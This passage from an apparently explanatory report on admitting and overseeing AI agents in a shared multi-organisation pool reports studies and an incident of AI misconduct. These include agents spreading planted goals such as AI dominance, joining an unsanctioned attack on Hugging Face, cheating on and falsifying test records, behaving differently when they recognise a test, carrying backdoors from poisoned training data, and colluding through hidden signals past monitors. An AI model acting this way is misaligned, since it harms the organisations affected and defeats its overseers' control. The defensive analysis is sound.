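The operator may also swap the model, or someone else may change a tool the agent calls. Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which one compromised tool passes instructions to agents at dozens of unconnected organisations. Reviewing tools is getting harder because agents now write many of them. The share of MCP tool servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, according to UK AI Security Institute research that Reid and colleagues cite.

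Budzyn and colleagues describe the "rug pull," a harmful update made after approval. They recommend tying approval to one version, identified by its hash, and checking each new version before accepting it. They add that examining an agent's code can't prove it is safe, so somebody also has to watch what it does.

Finally, the harmful behaviour may have been there from the start but appear only in certain situations. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden behaviour by corrupting a small fraction of a model's training examples. The behaviour survived later training, and the model leaked confidential information with over 80% success. A model may also respond badly to a situation its developers never tested, even if nobody planted the behaviour.

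| Cause | Present at admission? | Survives a cleared conversation? | Changes the approved software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | No | Only if the agent saved them | No |
| Altered memory | No | Yes | Not usually |
| Swapped model or tool | No | Yes | Yes, unless it runs on another company's machine |
| Harmful update | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goal that appears only in some situations | Yes | Yes | No |

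None of the five causes changes the agent's key. A hardware report can show a change in the software it measures, so it mainly helps detect swaps and updates.

### One altered member in a team of six

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested how one altered agent affects the agents it works with. They had six agents work on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One had an altered system prompt that gave it a new goal and told it to spread that goal, and its only tool was direct messaging. The researchers had bred these altered prompts over several generations to spread well. They counted another agent as converted only if that agent's own memory file clearly argued for the goal.

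One goal, the dominance of AI over humans, spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless goals, such as protecting whales, spread more widely. Some converted agents abandoned their assigned work, and those running Gemini 3 Flash often left files behind to preserve the goal. The most dangerous actions were rare. In one trial out of 20, agents began probing the cloud system around them.

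When the goals were harmful, agents running Gemini 3 Flash also often discussed converting or purging the holdouts. If a pool removed members by vote, converted members could use their valid votes to remove the honest ones.

A second experiment tested whether instructions could spread through a chain of strangers. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so only their files carried anything forward. Each converted agent then met a new one. Some of the messages asked for a specific action, such as deleting files. For these, the success rates at each meeting depended on where the spreading agent kept the instructions:

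| Spreading agent | Share of converted agents | Converts its next partner |
|---|---|---|
| The first, altered by the researchers | – | 61% |
| Stored the instructions in the file that defines its role | 88% | 55% |
| Stored them in another file | 12% | 17% |

Agents in the last group usually failed because they never tried to pass the instructions on. The average success rate for a converted agent, weighted by these shares, is about half. Papadopoulos and colleagues reason that the instructions tend to spread exponentially when each converted agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability of success. Here the threshold is about two, and every agent in a pool of six meets five others. Recovery would slow the spread. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models agents that chat in pairs and finds that infection keeps growing if a healthy agent's chance of infection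 is more than twice an infected agent's chance of recovery.

These rates are not a forecast for real pools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the instructions, while GPT-5.4, which had resisted the harmful goal in the coding team, was about as susceptible here as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task were less susceptible than idle ones, often because the task diverted them from passing the message on. When the researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, the same breeding method failed to produce a message that spread, and they found no very successful case on the real site. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but they have published their code and transcripts.

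Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions was the easiest defence tested and the most effective. It made the agent almost totally immune, even to messages bred to overcome the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded agents that had adopted such ideas to clean up their own files. The hospital can easily add a warning to its own agents' instructions, but it would need evidence that the pharmacy had done the same.

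A member can also do damage without converting anyone. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies a group whose manager agent combines the members' answers, some of them crafted to mislead it. The attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing ways of combining answers. The paper's new rule, which picks the answer most similar to a large enough subset of the others, resisted every attack tested. The rule relies on most members being honest, so it could fail if one altered member had converted several others, or if one operator had sent most of the agents.

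### Can a trial period predict later behaviour?

The pool could ask the pharmacy's agent to do some practice work before admitting it. The most direct evidence on whether this would help comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed the last answer from real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and later compared the rates with those after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

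When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, little better than chance. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It did better than that assumption mainly where rates had changed.

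The largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

A pool would have far fewer examples to work with. If an agent misbehaves in 35.2 tasks per 100,000, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in 1,000 trial tasks is

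1 − (1 − 0.000352)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 30%

The pharmacy's agent would therefore probably pass even if the trial tasks were perfectly realistic. The forecasts also covered only ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues separately tested agent tasks with heavy tool use and found simulating the tools' responses promising.

An agent might also behave differently because it recognises the trial. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records from tests and real use and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each closed family was the best at this. The measurement is imperfect, because the model that had produced a record of real use accounted for 11% of the variation in the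 scores.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. The evidence on whether models act on that recognition is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned openly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. This should concern a pool, because a model that behaves well in trials because it thinks it is being tested may behave worse after admission. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight models in which adding or removing such reasoning changed the answers only slightly. It also cites a study in which the effect differed between models in size and direction.

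More realistic trials should help. Williams and colleagues found that models tested on real conversations showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in ordinary use. The hospital could similarly use old claims as trial tasks. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic the details are.

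### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

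Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway, apparently because it would help the group to cheat on the test and because they tended to help their peers. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had also falsified parts of the record on a small scale.

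The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact private information. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents were often unreliable. They could not run the main model involved, and they were not asked to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

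Authentication and a hardware report would not have kept these agents out, because OpenAI had started them itself and they were running the intended models. A limit on agents per operator would not have helped by itself either, since OpenAI wanted to run that many.

Of these checks, only a behavioural trial is relevant to what went wrong, and even that might have missed the problem. The agents knew they were being tested and behaved this way anyway. Many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. A trial with solvable tasks and no other agents would have lacked two conditions that seem to have mattered.

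The incident also points to a risk in voting. Byzantine agreement and threshold signatures both assume that only a limited number of members misbehave. If agents influence each other as strongly as these did, a majority could start misbehaving within hours, and all of their votes would carry valid signatures. The incident happened inside one company, so it doesn't show how often agents from four organisations would act together.

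### Why a fresh key doesn't fix a changed agent

Post-compromise security locks out someone who has stolen an agent's keys, because the agent adds a new random value that the thief doesn't have. This doesn't help when planted text has changed the agent's behaviour, since nobody else needs to hold its keys. The agent picks the new random value itself or receives it from another member, and its behaviour stays changed after the keys are replaced, so the group could only lock out the agent itself.

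The equivalent of healing would be to restore the agent's instructions, memory and software from a clean copy. The chain experiment shows that clearing the conversation isn't enough, because the instructions survived in the agents' files. If the clean copy contains a goal that appears only in some situations, restoring it won't remove that goal. The other members also can't tell from the new keys whether the pharmacy has restored anything.

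Removal works better, but it doesn't undo what an agent has already done. The pharmacy's agent keeps what it has read, and its approved payments may have gone through. Reid and colleagues point out that other organisations act on an agent's commitments, for instance by shipping goods. They suggest a waiting period before large transactions become final, which gives people time to intervene but loses some of the speed that agents offer.

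Removing an agent also does not remove what it taught the others. In the chain experiment, agents converted by the first one went on to convert more without its help. If the pharmacy's agent had planted instructions in the insurer's memory files, removing the pharmacy would leave the insurer's agent in the pool, still changed by those instructions but with a clean membership record.

### Intent against identity

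These cases support the view that the industry is solving the wrong problem. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the identity systems now being built will show who an agent is but not whether to admit it. ZITADEL's *AI agents don't need to break in* makes a similar argument, although ZITADEL sells identity software. Suppose a user tells an agent to suggest changes without making any, and the agent loses track of that instruction. If its credential allows changes, any change it requests will look valid to the system.

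The July incident fits this argument well. It required no impersonation, and better proof of the agents' identities would not have helped OpenAI predict what they were about to do.

A group can do very little about an agent's bad intent unless it can identify the agent. To revoke the pharmacy's access, the members need to know which key to revoke. A spending limit works only if the agent can't start again under another name, and a court or an insurer needs to know which company is responsible for the loss. NIST likewise calls for a strong identity foundation for agents.

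Reid and colleagues consider incidents involving several organisations, where each keeps records of its own agents and somebody has to join those records together afterwards. They suggest a shared identity system, a log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each organisation on its own part of the record. The signature stops an organisation from later denying that it gave that account, though it doesn't prove that the action happened as described.

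On whether to keep identity checks, the reply is stronger than the objection, but it doesn't show that the checks are sufficient. Nobody can reliably read an agent's intent, and an intention that was harmless at admission may change later. Members can observe an agent's conduct, but they need identity to connect it to somebody. In practice, the dispute is mostly about how much to spend on checks after admission. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that identity organisations are already adding ways for people to approve what agents do.

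### Limits and repeated checks

Short-lived credentials are one of the most common recommendations. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends them based on the Hugging Face attack, and Budzyn and colleagues' design already uses them. Short lifetimes limit the harm from a stolen credential, but they help against an agent that has changed only if somebody checks the agent before renewing its credential. Even then, an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 360 actions on a one-hour credential.

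Narrow permissions have better support, because they limit the damage whatever the cause. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. They didn't have to break out of their test environment, because it allowed more than the evaluators had intended.

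The altered agent in the coding team had no tool except messages, yet it still converted other agents to its goal. The goal spread much less when the agent could message only one colleague, who then had to pass it on. For a pool, limits on which agents can message each other may therefore matter as much as limits on tools. Neither kind of limit would stop a claims agent from approving a false claim, since approving claims is its job.

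Permissions can also go out of date. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A second check just before the commitment would have prevented this. Such continuing authorisation suits facts that a system can look up, such as a spending limit or whether a credential has been revoked, but it is harder to apply to behaviour because there is no register of it to check.

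The usual recommendation is to monitor agents' behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance advises looking at the whole sequence of actions, because package installations, password lookups and outgoing requests are each ordinary on their own. Budzyn and colleagues add that an agent can be fully compromised while the usual measures of system health look normal. They want monitors to connect what an agent reads and writes with what its machine does, because otherwise an alert can't show whether a user's request, a planted instruction or a model's mistake caused the action.

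Monitoring also requires someone to act on its alerts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the company missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it plans tighter network access, confined execution, more monitoring, further alignment training and a centralised incident-response process. It also says the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. In a pool, the four organisations have no common manager, so they would have to agree in advance on who may suspend an agent and on what evidence.

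### Reputation

Members could also judge the pharmacy's agent by its record. If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean tasks would suggest a rate below 1%. This assumes that the next tasks resemble the earlier ones and that the agent hasn't changed, for example through a new model or a harmful update.

The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't time its cheating. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. The pharmacy's agent could handle 300 claims of £50 honestly and then, with its reputation at its best, cheat on one for £20,000.

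Reputation depends on agents keeping the same identity. An agent can escape a bad record by returning under a new name unless newcomers start with little trust, which also penalises honest newcomers. An operator can also invent reviewers to praise its own agents, as the register of agents on three blockchains suggests. These problems are smaller in a pool of four known organisations, because a bad record can attach to the pharmacy itself, which can't easily become a different company.

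### Encryption can hide misconduct

The pool encrypts its messages so that outsiders can't read patients' records. This also prevents outside monitors, such as a regulator or a service that looks for signs of collusion across many organisations, from reading the messages. Reid and colleagues recommend restricting agents to monitored channels, and monitoring the whole population of agents for patterns that no single organisation could see. Both are difficult if only members can read the messages.

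Each operator can still watch its own agents, because messages are readable on the machine where an agent writes or receives them. Budzyn and colleagues describe a tool that does this from within the operating system. But if the pharmacy itself is misbehaving, it may not look, or may not report what it finds. Two agents could also open a channel that the rest of the pool can't read.

Forward secrecy also makes investigation harder, because it relies on members deleting old keys. An investigator who recorded the pool's encrypted traffic in July couldn't read the messages in August, even with every member's help, unless somebody had kept readable copies. METR's investigation depended on such records, including the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. But a thief who breaks into an archive of readable copies gets the old messages that forward secrecy was meant to protect.

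The members could admit a monitor to the group and give it the keys, but it would then see everything they send to the group, and all four organisations would have to trust whoever ran it. Even a monitor that reads every message can miss some communication. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-4o agents developed the kind of subtle signalling that hidden collusion would need, and agents might also signal through the size of a bid or the timing of an action.
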